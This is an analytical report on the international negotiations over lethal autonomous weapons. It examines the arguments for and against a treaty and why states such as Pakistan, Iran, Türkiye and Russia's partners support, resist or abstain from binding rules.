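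South Korea and Japan sponsored the American-backed draft articles and joined the British statement. Both rely on American protection and are close to North Korea and China. Japan has said it has no plans to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons. South Korea has put more of its effort into the wider subject of military AI, on which it and the Netherlands sponsor the annual resolution. The Dutch delegate who introduced the resolution in 2025 told the United Nations committee that the sponsors did not presume "a fixed endpoint".

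### Does existing law already cover autonomous weapons?

Humanitarian law judges an attack by what the attacker does and should have foreseen, whatever the weapon. A commander who sends a drone that cannot tell a soldier from a farmer into a village already breaks the law, just like one who shells the village without looking. Cruise missiles and guided bombs came under the same rules without a treaty of their own. A new treaty could do harm, because lawyers might argue that it permits whatever it does not mention, and negotiators who need everyone's consent might settle for weaker wording than existing law.

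The Red Cross replies that humanitarian law does not sufficiently address the specific risks of autonomous weapons. If a weapon may strike at any time in the next two hours, the commander has to make the legal judgement about expected harm to civilians before knowing which truck it will hit or who will be standing nearby. The road may be empty at launch and full of wedding guests ninety minutes later. Existing law does not fix how long a single "attack" may last or how wide an area it may cover, so one army could allow ten minutes and another ten hours, and both could claim to comply.

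American officials conceded part of this in *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020), when they asked the expert group to clarify the requirements of humanitarian law. They gave the reason that these requirements often depend on how a military uses a weapon. Both camps therefore think the law needs clarifying, but they disagree about whether a treaty should do it or each government should remain free to do it for itself.

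"Existing law" also means different things to different governments. Russia's delegate told the committee that human rights law applies only in peacetime, but the International Court of Justice found in 1996 that it still applies in war. This matters to states that have been hit, because under human rights law a government may normally kill only when it has no other way to protect life, and many drone strikes would fail that test.

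The argument from existing law shows that autonomous weapons are already subject to law, but not that states agree on what the law requires of these weapons. Twelve years of talks in Geneva suggest that they don't. The argument is also hard to reconcile with opposition to a binding text. If the draft articles merely restate duties that already bind the United States, it would give up little by signing them as a treaty except the freedom to decide later what those duties mean.

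### Would autonomous weapons spare civilians?

Soldiers get tired, frightened and angry, and many civilians die because a soldier had only seconds to decide whether a man was holding a rifle or a shovel. A machine does not need to shoot first to protect itself. It can wait until the target leaves a crowded street, use a smaller warhead because it hits more accurately, and break off the attack faster than an operator on a satellite link could if a child runs into view. If such weapons worked, a ban would lead to civilian deaths that they could have prevented.

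The United States and Russia both make versions of this argument. The United States' *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020) treats using the new technology for humanitarian benefit as one of the main challenges before the expert group. It cites one of the group's eleven guiding principles, which recognises that the technology can help armies comply with humanitarian law. Russia goes further and claims that autonomous weapons can reduce errors and miscalculations, but it gives no figures in its 2024 or 2025 statement.

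Campaigners reply that autonomous weapons can behave unpredictably and make fatal errors. They also have a point about precision, because a weapon can hit its exact target and still kill the wrong people. On 28 February 2026 American bombs struck a school in Minab, Iran, and killed at least 175 people. The targeting drew on Maven, an AI system that Palantir operates. Bot Mutiny relays a finding that neither Maven nor the people who reviewed its data had flagged that the site was now a school, so better aim would not have prevented the deaths.

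Minab does not settle the question in the campaigners' favour either. People reviewed the data from Maven, an AI targeting support system, and they missed the school too. The case shows that human review can fail, as defenders of autonomy argue.

The harm to people living under strikes depends as much on the number of strikes as on the precision of each one, but supporters of autonomy usually compare single strikes. If an autonomous weapon killed half as many civilians per strike as a remotely piloted drone, but was so cheap and easy to use that a government launched three times as many strikes, it would kill 50% more civilians overall.

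No government has published a comparison of civilian deaths from autonomous and remotely piloted strikes under similar conditions, so the precision argument is still a plausible forecast. Even if correct, it would count against a total ban but not against the two-tier approach, which would let armies use autonomous weapons against tanks, radars and missiles. It matters most for the Red Cross's proposal to ban autonomous weapons that target people, because better judgement could save the most lives in such attacks, where it is also hardest for machines to achieve.

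### Are the definitions ready, and would rivals cheat?

A treaty must distinguish banned weapons from permitted ones in a way that soldiers and engineers can recognise. Too broad a ban would outlaw the guns that protect warships from missiles, while a very narrow one would cover only weapons that nobody wants. Russia complained in 2024 that the resolution mixed the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems" with the broader "autonomous weapons systems", which could create legal uncertainty. The United States preferred from the beginning to identify the weapons' characteristics without defining them, as its *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017) explained.

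This objection has been much weaker since September 2026, when the expert group adopted a text that describes the weapons. Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged states to adopt the draft "in either its current form or a stronger one" and praised its structure of prohibitions and regulations. States still disagree on some points, such as whether "lethal" should exclude weapons that only destroy equipment, but they usually settle such disputes during negotiations. The states that banned cluster munitions in 2008 were still arguing over the definition at the conference that adopted the treaty. In a forum that works by consensus, a government that demands agreement on definitions first can also block that agreement indefinitely.

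The fear that other states would cheat is harder to answer. In 2023 Breaking Defense summarised the American worry that a treaty would put countries that complied with it at a disadvantage. Inspectors cannot count the software updates that make a drone autonomous as they can count missile silos. A state that kept its word might face an enemy whose drones could keep attacking after jamming cut their radio links, while its own could not. Similarly, in 2025 the United States, France and Britain rejected a proposed treaty on weapons in space partly because it had no reliable means of verification.

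Supporters of a treaty can point out that most rules on the conduct of war work without inspectors. The protocol on blinding lasers has none, and governments have largely kept to it. But few armies were tempted to break that ban, because blinding lasers offered little advantage on the battlefield, and autonomous drones could decide battles. Evidence of a violation would also be scarce, because investigators may not be able to tell from the wreckage whether a person or a program chose the target, and the attacker would hold the records.

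The cheating argument is therefore a strong objection to a ban on possessing the technology and a weaker one to limits on how armies use it. It also undermines the American alternative of voluntary guidelines, since a government that would cheat on a treaty would be unlikely to follow them. One advantage of guidelines for a worried military is that it can abandon them as soon as its rival does.

### Is national review enough?

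Governments that oppose a treaty often point to their own checks on new weapons. Article 36 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires parties to determine whether a new weapon would be lawful. The United States never joined that protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. A Pentagon directive, updated in January 2023, requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Unlike diplomats in Geneva, reviewers can see classified test results and send a design back to the engineers.

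Each government reviews its own weapons, usually in secret, and only a minority of states are known to have a regular procedure for doing so. Before a weapon is fielded, reviewers also cannot foresee every place it will operate or every software update it will receive. The Pentagon directive binds only the American military, Pentagon officials can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, and a later administration can rewrite the directive. A Somali official who wanted to know why a weapon had struck a particular house would have no right to see the review.

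Treaty supporters are right that national review cannot replace common rules. A treaty would still need national review, because only the state that owns a weapon could test it against the new limits.

### Programmes, exports and strikes abroad

Governments rarely say that they oppose a treaty because they want the weapon. Outsiders have to infer such interests, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

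The evidence best supports a link between these powers' positions and their weapons programmes. In September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star general, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of a report in The Intercept. This suggests that the US government expects to use autonomous weapons. Ukraine reported in July 2026 that an AI-guided Russian drone had hit a propane tank at a fuel station in Zaporizhzhia. But weapons programmes alone do not explain how states vote. The United States voted for the resolution in 2024, a year after the Biden administration launched Replicator, a plan to field thousands of autonomous drones.

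Exports give Israel and China a further reason for caution. Israel sold almost $15 billion worth of arms abroad in 2024, and its companies have sold the Harpy and the Harop to several countries. Chinese firms sell armed drones across Africa and the Middle East. A treaty covering these weapons could shrink the market even if neither country joined, because customers who joined would stop buying. This motive is a reasonable inference from the trade, but neither government cites it.

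The evidence that governments want to protect their freedom to strike abroad is weaker, because none of the main proposals would ban the kind of strike that the United States and Israel have mostly carried out so far. If governments do have this motive, it must concern future strikes, with weapons that no longer need a crew for every drone or a radio link that an enemy could jam.

France's position is hard to explain by interests alone. It is the world's second-largest arms exporter, it flew armed drones over Mali until 2022, and it is developing autonomous systems. Yet it signed the call for a strict mandate to negotiate a treaty. A ban limited to weapons that rewrite their own rules would barely restrict France, and France could expect a lot of influence over how strict the rules for all other weapons became.

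## Why being struck leads some states to demand a binding ban

In May 2013, Pakistan became the first country to call for a ban on autonomous weapons. American drones were still firing missiles into its tribal areas along the Afghan border, and its diplomats cited those drones as a reason for the ban.

### Pakistan's call in 2013

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer, investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations. In a report to the UN Human Rights Council, he urged states to suspend work on "lethal autonomous robotics", an early name for autonomous weapons, until they had agreed on rules. When the Council debated the report in Geneva, Pakistan's delegate, Mariam Aftab, said that a suspension was not enough and that states should "consider a ban" on the use of these weapons, according to the transcript in *Report on outreach on the UN report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* (Wareham,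 2013). In the official summary by UN Geneva (2013), which is slightly stronger, Pakistan recommended prohibition outright. Pakistan also spoke that day for the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, a group of more than 50 states, but the summary of that speech includes no call for a ban.

Britain's delegate openly opposed a ban and separated drones, whose human crews choose the targets, from the weapons in Heyns's report. Aftab, whose case depended on connecting the two, agreed with Heyns that autonomous weapons would take the problems of drones "to their factual and legal extreme", and added that drones had shown how hard it is to restrict a weapon once armies have it. Pakistan never asked for a ban on drones. In October 2013 its ambassador Zamir Akram called for international norms to govern armed drones, according to The Express Tribune's *General Assembly panel* (2013).

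Iran's delegate went further than Aftab and accused the United States of already using autonomous robots in Pakistan and Afghanistan. The American delegate answered that human operators controlled the drones' weapons at all times. Iran has since abstained in all three Assembly votes on autonomous weapons, so anger about drone strikes does not by itself make a government support a treaty.

### No way to answer in kind

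Aftab told the council that when one side "bears only economic costs" and its fighters face no danger, the result "is no longer war but one-sided killing". Many of the crews who fired at the tribal areas sat in the United States, where neither the militants nor the Pakistani army could reach them. Pakistan's air force could probably have shot the drones down, but that would have meant a break with the government that paid for much of its equipment. A state in that position cannot deter the next strike by threatening to strike back, so a treaty is one of the few things that might restrain the stronger country.

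Aftab's written text also mentioned developing countries "who may not have access to this technology", but she left those words out when she spoke. Pakistan unveiled its own military drones six months later. She may have left the words out because her government did not want to appear helpless, or because each speaker had only three minutes.

### A lower threshold for war

A government that expects to lose soldiers has to justify a war to its parliament and to the soldiers' families. Pakistan argued in its *Proposal for an international legal instrument on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2023), a working paper for the expert group, that autonomous weapons would remove most of that burden and so "lower the threshold for nations to start wars". It also warned that having such weapons could tempt a state to strike first.

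Pakistan's history gives this argument some support. In September 2008, American commandos carried out a ground raid on a village in South Waziristan. Pakistan protested so strongly that the United States largely gave up such raids, but it increased its drone strikes over the following months. Both governments found it easier to accept attacks that put no American soldiers on Pakistani soil.

Without drones, however, the United States might have bombed from crewed aircraft or pushed for a larger ground war, and either could have killed more people. Drones had also already removed nearly all the danger to the attacker, so autonomy could reduce it only slightly further. Autonomy would instead save labour. The US Air Force has needed well over a hundred people to keep a single drone patrol airborne around the clock, so the supply of crews limits the number of strikes. Pakistan's argument is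 therefore stronger if it focuses on autonomy reducing the labour needed for strikes rather than the danger to the attacker.

### Errors made far away

Sierra Leone's ambassador, Yvette Stevens, asked the council in 2013 who would be to blame when a robot broke the law. The question matters most to people who live under the strikes, because they suffer from the mistakes but have no part in building or testing the weapons. In a 2023 paper, Pakistan blamed biased data for some of these mistakes and warned that faster weapons are harder to predict. It would ban any autonomous weapon whose effects people cannot adequately predict, understand and explain.

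In the tribal areas, many men carried rifles and travelled in groups without belonging to any militant organisation. The CIA sometimes fired at people whose names it did not know because they behaved as it expected militants to. In March 2011 a drone strike in Datta Khel hit an open-air meeting where elders were settling a dispute over a chromite mine. It killed around 40 people, who by most accounts were mainly civilians. People made that mistake, but an engineer who had never seen a tribal meeting and trained a program on the same patterns of behaviour would build it into every copy of the weapon.

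A struck state's best reason for wanting binding rules, and not just promises, is that it cannot check whether other states keep their promises. Pakistan considers national weapons reviews useful but insufficient, because other states cannot verify them. It has also asked for mechanisms to provide redress for suspected violations. Common testing standards and a duty to investigate and compensate would address much of the same complaint without a ban.

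### Strikes without consent

Pakistan's paper also warns that autonomous weapons could make it easier to carry out "targeted killings in the territory of other states". In Pakistan, this was the main complaint about the American drones. On 9 May 2013, three weeks before Aftab spoke, the Peshawar High Court ruled the strikes illegal and told the government to take the matter to the United Nations.

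Officials had been less consistent than the judges. Pervez Musharraf, who was president until 2008, told CNN in April 2013 that his government had approved a few of the strikes. It is therefore hard to know how many of the strikes breached Pakistan's sovereignty and how many embarrassed a government that had approved them.

The argument also applies to weapons controlled by people. If a foreign state fires a missile into Pakistan without permission, the effect on Pakistan's sovereignty is the same whether a person or a program chose the target. Autonomy could make such attacks easier to deny, because a drone that needs no radio link gives investigators no signal to trace. Pakistan's paper mentions "anonymous and clandestine operations", but this concern is narrower than the one that led Pakistanis to protest in the streets.

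### A machine that decides on death

In 2014 Akram called autonomous weapons "illegal, unethical, inhumane and unaccountable", according to The Express Tribune's *Terminators coming* (2014). Radio Pakistan reported that a later delegate, Husham Ahmed, told the General Assembly's First Committee that any weapon that leaves life-and-death decisions to a machine is "by nature unethical". The reasoning is that a person can recognise a target as a human being and decide not to kill, while a machine only matches sensor data to a profile.

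Sceptics can point out that older weapons also fail to respect human dignity. An artillery crew does not see the people its shells kill, and a tired drone operator may hardly think about them. But this does not show that armies should go further in the same direction.

Being struck has little to do with this argument. Mexico's delegate raised it in the same debate in 2013, and Ecuador's diplomats have repeated it for years. It may be the most widely shared objection to autonomous weapons, so it cannot explain why Pakistan acted earlier than other states.

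### From a speech to a draft treaty

Pakistan's demand has become more precise over time. In 2013 and 2014 its diplomats spoke simply of a ban. By 2023 they were proposing a new two-tier protocol to the CCW. It would ban weapons that operate without "human control over the decision to use force". All other autonomous weapons would have to stay within limits of time and area, attack only objects that are military by nature, operate only where no civilians are present, and let a person interrupt them at any stage. Pakistan wants the rules to cover development and deployment as well as use, and it calls verification a key ingredient.

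Pakistan continued to press the issue in September 2025, when Defence Minister Khawaja Asif told the Security Council that military AI without human control could destabilise the world, according to Arab News' *Pakistan urges UN governance of military AI* (2025). Two months later, in a paper by Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025), Pakistan was among the parties that declared themselves ready to negotiate.

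In March 2026, several delegations in Geneva objected to the phrase "human control" because it does not appear in existing humanitarian law. Pakistan replied that the test should be whether the safeguards can meet this century's challenges, according to *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026). On the last day, Pakistan's delegate recalled a 2023 session that ran until one or two in the morning and ended with tired diplomats "deleting almost everything from the report". The automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records a request to preserve the agreed text, preferably as an annex, to prevent a repeat.

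### Is it really about India?

Pakistan has fought several wars with India, which has a larger economy and larger armed forces. An arms race in autonomous weapons would probably favour India, so Pakistan would have good reason to want a treaty even if no American drone had ever crossed its border.

Pakistan's record on nuclear weapons supports this explanation. For years it has blocked talks on a treaty to end the production of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in bombs, because it would let India keep a larger stock. A government that cared about disarmament for its own sake would probably not do that. Pakistan favours treaties that would stop India from gaining an advantage but resists those that would preserve an advantage India already has. The 2023 paper ends with a warning that, without rules, states will have to "defend themselves with the capabilities at their disposal"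 against their perceived adversaries. It names no adversary, but Pakistani officers would take it to mean India.

The timing fits American drones better than Indian ones, because in 2013 India had few if any armed drones and Aftab referred to drones already in use. In *Norm-making and the Global South* (2019), an article on the Geneva talks, the political scientist Ingvild Bode found that most governments of the Global South at first regarded autonomous weapons as science fiction. Bode names Pakistan as the exception, "not least due to the history of targeted killing" by drones on its territory.

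Rivalry can also be a reason to avoid a ban. An article by ISSRA, a research institute at Pakistan's National Defence University, described the early call for a ban as possibly "a bit premature", since India was bound to develop such weapons. ISSRA's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* nevertheless recommends that Pakistan keep working towards a treaty, but at the General Assembly, where opponents would have less power to block it. In 2023 Pakistan instead asked for a protocol under the CCW, which would give India a veto but also make Pakistan unlikely to face a strict treaty that India had no part in writing.

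In May 2025 India sent Harop loitering munitions over Pakistan, and the Pakistani army said it had shot down 25 of them in one day. Pakistan has now been struck by both the United States and India, so it is hard to separate the influence of American strikes on its position from that of its rivalry with India. Most likely, American drones led Pakistan to speak first, and the rivalry with India explains why it wants verification and limits on development, which would matter less against a distant superpower than against a neighbour in an arms race.

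### What Pakistan's own drones change

Pakistan's army has flown armed drones since 2015, when it first used one against militants in North Waziristan. It has also bought Chinese and Turkish models, and it now strikes targets in Afghanistan. Pakistan's support for a ban did not fade after 2015, as it should have if the country had wanted a ban only because it lacked armed drones. The 2023 paper is Pakistan's most detailed proposal so far.

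This is weaker evidence of principle than it seems, because the ban Pakistan proposes would not cover its own drones, which have an operator who chooses their targets. Afghan villagers could now turn almost all of Aftab's 2013 arguments against Pakistan, since they cannot strike back in kind and did not consent. The evidence would be stronger if Pakistan's army acquired drones that choose targets without an operator and its diplomats still asked for the ban.

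### Palestine, Iraq and Sudan

Palestine has no vote at the UN in New York, but it is a full party to the CCW and can block a decision there like any other party. It has used that seat more actively than most governments. In 2021 Palestinian diplomats delivered joint statements for a group of ten or eleven states, according to the speaker lists in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2021). In a 2022 paper, Palestine, Mexico, New Zealand, Nigeria and other states insisted that "human beings must make the decisions" on the use of force. In 2023 Palestine submitted its own proposal to ban autonomous weapons that target people.

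Palestine's partners in the 2021 group included Costa Rica, Uruguay, Panama and the Philippines, which had not faced repeated foreign drone strikes. Palestine's experience may explain its effort, but the joint texts had to suit all the partners, so they are limited evidence of its motives.

Iraq joined the governments calling for a ban in November 2017. American and allied aircraft were then still bombing the Islamic State group in Iraq at the Iraqi government's request, and Iraq had been flying its own Chinese armed drones for two years. Foreign strikes without consent therefore probably do not explain its position at the time. They became a much larger grievance in January 2020, when an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani at Baghdad airport and Iraq complained to the Security Council. But Iraq did not become a leading voice for a treaty afterwards. Speaker lists for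 the 2021 sessions show that Pakistan spoke more than twenty times and Iraq only occasionally, and Iraq was not among the governments that declared in November 2025 that they were ready to negotiate.

Sudan is not a party to the CCW, so the African Group, which speaks for the continent's governments, has mostly represented its interests in Geneva. In an April 2018 statement quoted by Bode, the group condemned "allowing machines to decide who lives or dies" and whose life is "acceptable as collateral damage". Sudan's government is more urgently concerned with the supply of drones to its enemies. It accuses the United Arab Emirates of providing them, which the Emirates deny, and it cut diplomatic relations in May 2025 after drones hit Port Sudan. A ban on autonomous weapons would not stop such deliveries, which may be why Sudan has left the subject to others.

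### Support from states that drones rarely reach

By November 2026 about 100 countries backed binding rules, according to *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International. Fourteen UN members count as struck states, including those that also strike others. Even if all fourteen were among the 100, more than 80 supporters would have no experience of being struck.

Some of the strongest support for a binding ban comes from Latin America and the Caribbean. A meeting in Costa Rica in February 2023 produced the region's joint call, the Belén communiqué, and the Caribbean Community adopted its own declaration in Trinidad and Tobago that September. US attacks on alleged drug-smuggling boats in the Caribbean cannot have caused either text, because they began two years later. In April 2024, members of ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, followed with the Freetown communiqué.

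The African Group had backed a ban in Geneva in April 2018, but at first few of its members joined the later call for negotiations. Only five of the 44 governments behind the joint paper of November 2025 were African (Angola, Lesotho, Mozambique, Nigeria and Sierra Leone). Angola, Mozambique and Nigeria had joined only that month, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?* (2025). Varella counted more than 40 supporters of negotiations at the start of the expert group's session in March 2026 and more than 70 at the end, after a group of African states had joined. Mali and Niger are the only African struck states that belong to the convention, so most of the newcomers must have had reasons other than being struck.

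### Nothing to give up, and much to fear

The simplest reason is that these governments have little to lose from a treaty. A country that neither has autonomous weapons nor plans to build them gives up nothing by banning them, and it gains some protection if larger states accept the same ban. Many African armies fly armed drones, but with human operators. *The Global South and Autonomous Weapons Controls*, a summary by the Vienna research centre VCDNP of an article by Alexander Hoppenbrouwers, finds that small states of the Global South tend to want strict rules, while large ones such as China and India are acquiring AI-enabled weapons.

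Having little to lose explains why a government would support a ban but not why it would work for one, since a state with no stake in a subject can also ignore it. Support does not always last, either. In 2013 Argentina spoke for the Latin American and Caribbean group, which worried about an arms race that would divide states, and in 2021 it belonged to the group of ten with Palestine. After a change of government, it abstained on the 2025 resolution.

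Fear of armed groups gives some of these governments a more urgent reason to demand a ban. Stevens warned in 2013 that the robots could "fall into the wrong hands", and Brazil raised the same danger. Cartels in Mexico and guerrillas in Colombia already drop explosives from commercial drones. At the United Nations' *First Committee, 15th plenary meeting* (2025), the Dominican Republic's delegate listed autonomous weapons with small arms and landmines as weapons that fuel conflict, and complained that arms were being diverted to non-state groups. Ecuador's delegate described an alarming expansion of "drug terrorist groups", but that speech was about guns and ammunition.

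A treaty would help less against this danger than its supporters imply, because cartels would not sign it and someone with a commercial drone and freely available software may not need weapons from a state's arsenal. But states that never build cheap autonomous weapons cannot lose them to thieves or sell them to a friendly militia, and export limits would make the more capable models harder to obtain.

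### A record of making treaties

Latin American governments made their region a nuclear-weapon-free zone in 1967, and ECOWAS states have had a binding convention on small arms since 2006. Their diplomats know how such treaties come about and whom to call. Bode argues that this treaty-making deserves more attention. Scholars of international relations have often described western states as creating new norms, meaning shared standards of acceptable conduct, and the Global South as receiving them. She points to the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which western allies of the United States mostly boycotted. Of the 122 states that voted for it, 98 were from the Global South.

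She found the same pattern in the talks on autonomous weapons. In 2014 only five supporters of a ban spoke formally in Geneva, but by 2018 there were 18, nearly all from the Global South. They used the CCW as a platform and worked closely with campaigners, as Norway and Canada had done over landmines and cluster munitions.

Her figures show more clearly that the Global South took part than that it led. By early 2019, 39 of the 72 parties from the Global South had made a formal contribution, against 35 of the 53 others, so northern governments were still more likely to contribute. The joint paper of November 2025 had 20 European supporters, compared with 12 from Latin America and the Caribbean. Four of the five governments that submitted it were European, so the Global South has made the norm together with part of Europe.

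A lack of money and staff limits what the others can do. *Strained missions*, an interview study with diplomats in Geneva, describes how small states struggle to find time and expertise for the talks although autonomous weapons threaten them. This helps explain why regional declarations matter so much to them, because one well-prepared conference can give a dozen overstretched ministries a position.

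### The colonial reading

Some scholars link the dispute to older inequalities. *Weaponized Artificial Intelligence & Stagnation in the CCW* (Zafonte, 2018) connects the divide between North and South with the historically unequal burdens of technology. In *Non Western Thought in Negotiations on Killer Robots*, an interview by the Pakistani law institute RSIL, the researcher Ishmael Bhila discusses the talks from the perspective of the Global South. He uses decolonial theory, which examines how colonial hierarchies survive in present institutions, to study who takes part in making the law.

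In the 1920s, Britain's air force bombed villages in Iraq and Waziristan because aircraft were cheaper than garrisons. American drones attacked both places less than a century later. Pakistani diplomats can easily see the pattern, and one of them, Aftab, told the council that developing countries had borne the brunt of wars since the Cold War.

But nearly the whole Global South shares a colonial past, and its governments disagree about a ban. Britain ruled both India and Pakistan, yet India's *Emerging Technologies in the area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* argues that the new technology could improve compliance with humanitarian law. Colonial history may explain why so many governments distrust rules that the strongest armies write for themselves, but not which of them want a ban.

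Hoppenbrouwers's article raises a harder problem for explanations based on victimhood. According to the VCDNP summary, middle-sized states of the Global South that face armed violence at home or nearby are generally less supportive of limits. A government that is losing soldiers to insurgents may see autonomous drones as a weapon it needs.

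## Why other struck states abstain or hold back

Most struck states vote for General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons but do little more. Apart from Russia and Israel, the struck states that have voted against such a resolution or abstained at least once are Mali, Niger, Syria, Iran and Ukraine.

A government whose country has been struck may still not support a ban because it makes or buys drones itself, relies on an ally that opposes a treaty, or invited the strikes. It may also need autonomous weapons to survive a war, or fear that new rules would cut off its access to technology.

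### Iran, a target that makes drones

Pakistan called for a ban when it had no armed drones, whereas Iran has been building military drones since its war with Iraq in the 1980s. Some of Iran's fighter jets date from before the 1979 revolution, and sanctions have kept it from buying many newer ones, so it relies on drones and missiles for much of what richer countries do with crewed aircraft. Its best-known drone is the Shahed-136, a cheap propeller-driven model that explodes on impact. Iran supplied it to Russia in 2022, and Russia now builds its own version and launches thousands a month at Ukraine. Iran has also armed the Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon with drones.

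A government in this position can strike back, as Iran did against Israel in June 2025, so it depends less on a treaty to restrain its enemies. A ban could also limit its own weapons. For example, a ban could stop Iran from fitting a later version of the Shahed-136 with a camera and software that finds targets by itself, though it would not affect the standard model, which flies to coordinates a planner has entered.

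Iran's diplomats gave other reasons for abstaining in November 2023, according to the United Nations' *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023). They said that the resolution did not clearly define lethal autonomous weapons and that human rights did not belong in it. They also objected to its mention of regional events and of a meeting that had deliberately excluded some states. They wanted the expert group in Geneva to concentrate on the members of the convention, which is odd because Iran is not a member. Perhaps Iran wanted to keep a group it had not joined from writing rules for it.

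All four reasons concern wording and procedure. A government might well give such reasons to protect its drone programme, but it might also give them because it distrusts resolutions drafted in Europe. The Assembly's votes of December 2025 give the second explanation some support. By the UN's count, Iran was also one of five states that abstained on the milder resolution on military AI.

Saudi Arabia also abstained on both resolutions. In September 2019 drones and cruise missiles hit its oil plants at Abqaiq and Khurais, cutting its output by about half for several days. In July 2023 Saudi Arabia agreed to buy Akinci drones from Türkiye and to build some of them at home. It has since abstained in all three Assembly votes on autonomous weapons. The attack seems to have increased Saudi Arabia's interest in drones more than its interest in a treaty.

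### Türkiye as seller and Ethiopia as buyer

Türkiye, which no foreign state is bombing, shows how a drone industry can shape a government's position. Its largest drone maker, Baykar, has sold the remotely piloted Bayraktar TB2 to more than 30 countries. Another Turkish firm, STM, makes the Kargu, a small loitering munition. UN investigators reported in 2021 that Kargus had hunted retreating fighters in Libya the year before, and that the drones' software let them attack without a link to an operator. STM replied that an operator always picks the target. The investigators did not show that any Kargu had chosen a target by itself.

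In September 2026 Türkiye let the expert group adopt its set of elements but put a long list of reservations on record, according to the United Nations transcript. Its delegate repeated that Türkiye did not want the talks to lead to a binding treaty or lay the ground for one. She said the passages on human judgement and control did not require constant human control over every phase of a weapon's use, and that a weapon could still act by itself within limits a person had authorised beforehand. She added that nothing in the report should restrict legitimate research and industry, or oblige a state to share its proprietary technology, source code or training data.

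Few governments have stated an industrial interest so plainly. Türkiye's 2025 votes are also consistent with that interest, since it abstained on autonomous weapons but not on military AI. At the November 2026 review conference, it was again among the states preferring a non-binding agreement, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report.

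But Türkiye is wary of new legal duties in general. It never joined the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, and it has fought Kurdish militants at home and across its borders for decades. Its delegate insisted that "must" in the expert group's text only described obligations a state already had. A government with no drone industry could make the same argument, so exports probably account for only part of Türkiye's resistance.

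Buying drones does not seem to have the same effect. Ethiopia's army acquired Turkish, Chinese and Iranian drones during its war against forces from the northern region of Tigray. In January 2022 one of its drone strikes hit a camp for displaced people in the town of Dedebit and killed more than 50. Yet Ethiopia has never opposed the Assembly's resolution or abstained on it.

The most likely reason is that Ethiopia would lose nothing under the proposed rules, which would not ban the drones it has bought because operators choose their targets. Türkiye has more at stake because its companies want to sell the next generation of drones. The difference may shrink once those drones reach the market and Ethiopia has to decide whether to buy them.

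### Did the war of 2026 change Iran's mind?

The war with Israel in June 2025 did not change Iran's vote on autonomous weapons. Iran's delegate spoke on a different resolution the afternoon the First Committee took up the issue that November, but the transcript in the United Nations' *First Committee, 26th plenary meeting* (2025) shows no Iranian explanation of its position. Iran abstained in the full Assembly a month later.

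On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader. In his *Statement before CD 10 March 2026* (2026), Iran's ambassador in Geneva, Ali Bahreini, called the attack an "unprovoked and unlawful act of aggression". Iran now had a strong reason to want rules on military AI in particular, because the American targeting drew on Maven and one of the first strikes hit the school in Minab.

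An Iranian organisation has asked for binding rules. Hossein Kolivand, the head of the Iranian Red Crescent, said it had formally proposed an annex to the Geneva Conventions, according to Iran Daily's *Iran proposes Geneva Conventions update to regulate AI in warfare*. The annex would deal with autonomous targeting, cyber warfare and military decisions that rely on algorithms, so it would probably cover AI targeting support such as Maven, which the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons leave out. But the Red Crescent is a relief organisation and does not set Iran's policy on arms control.

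Iran's diplomats do not object in principle to banning weapons by treaty. In an August 2026 speech to the Conference on Disarmament, Iran's Foreign Ministry (2026) raised the need for a universal, legally binding ban on new types of weapons of mass destruction. If, as it says, Iran does not make such weapons, it could support that ban without giving anything up, whereas a ban on autonomous weapons might restrict something it does make.

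In November 2026 Iran was reportedly among the states that expressed "support or willingness" for a new protocol. The source is Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian report, which quotes no Iranian delegate. The summary groups Iran with China and European states, and these states cannot all have meant the same thing. The United Nations transcript shows that Iran did not speak in September when the conference's preparatory meeting discussed the next mandate. Iran's 2026 statements make the report plausible but do not confirm that its government would accept binding limits on its own autonomous weapons.

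Iran would also have risked little by being willing. A protocol would bind Iran only if it joined both the convention and the protocol, and Russia's objections made a binding text unlikely anyway. Iran's vote on the 2026 resolution in the full Assembly will be a better test. If Iran votes yes after three abstentions, the second war has probably changed its policy.

### Governments close to Russia

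The struck states that do not strike others withheld four votes between 2023 and 2025, and in each case the government was close to Russia. Russian aircraft had helped keep Bashar al-Assad in power in Syria since 2015. Russian mercenaries had fought for Mali's military rulers since late 2021. Niger's generals turned to Moscow after their coup in July 2023. A government that depends on foreign soldiers or aircraft to survive has good reason to vote as its protector wishes.

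Before the committee vote of November 2025, Russia's delegate said it would oppose the resolution and called on like-minded states "to follow our example", according to the United Nations transcript. Mali and Niger did not follow. Both had already voted yes in December 2024, although Niger by then relied on Russia more than it had when it abstained. Russian military trainers had arrived in Niger in April 2024, and the last American troops had left by September, after giving up a large drone base near Agadez.

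Mali and Niger had not turned away from Russia in general. Euromaidan Press' *UNGA backs Ukraine’s peace resolution with 107 votes* (2026) lists both among the twelve states that voted in February 2026 against a General Assembly resolution supporting Ukraine. The other ten were Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Nicaragua, Burkina Faso, Burundi, Eritrea and Sudan.

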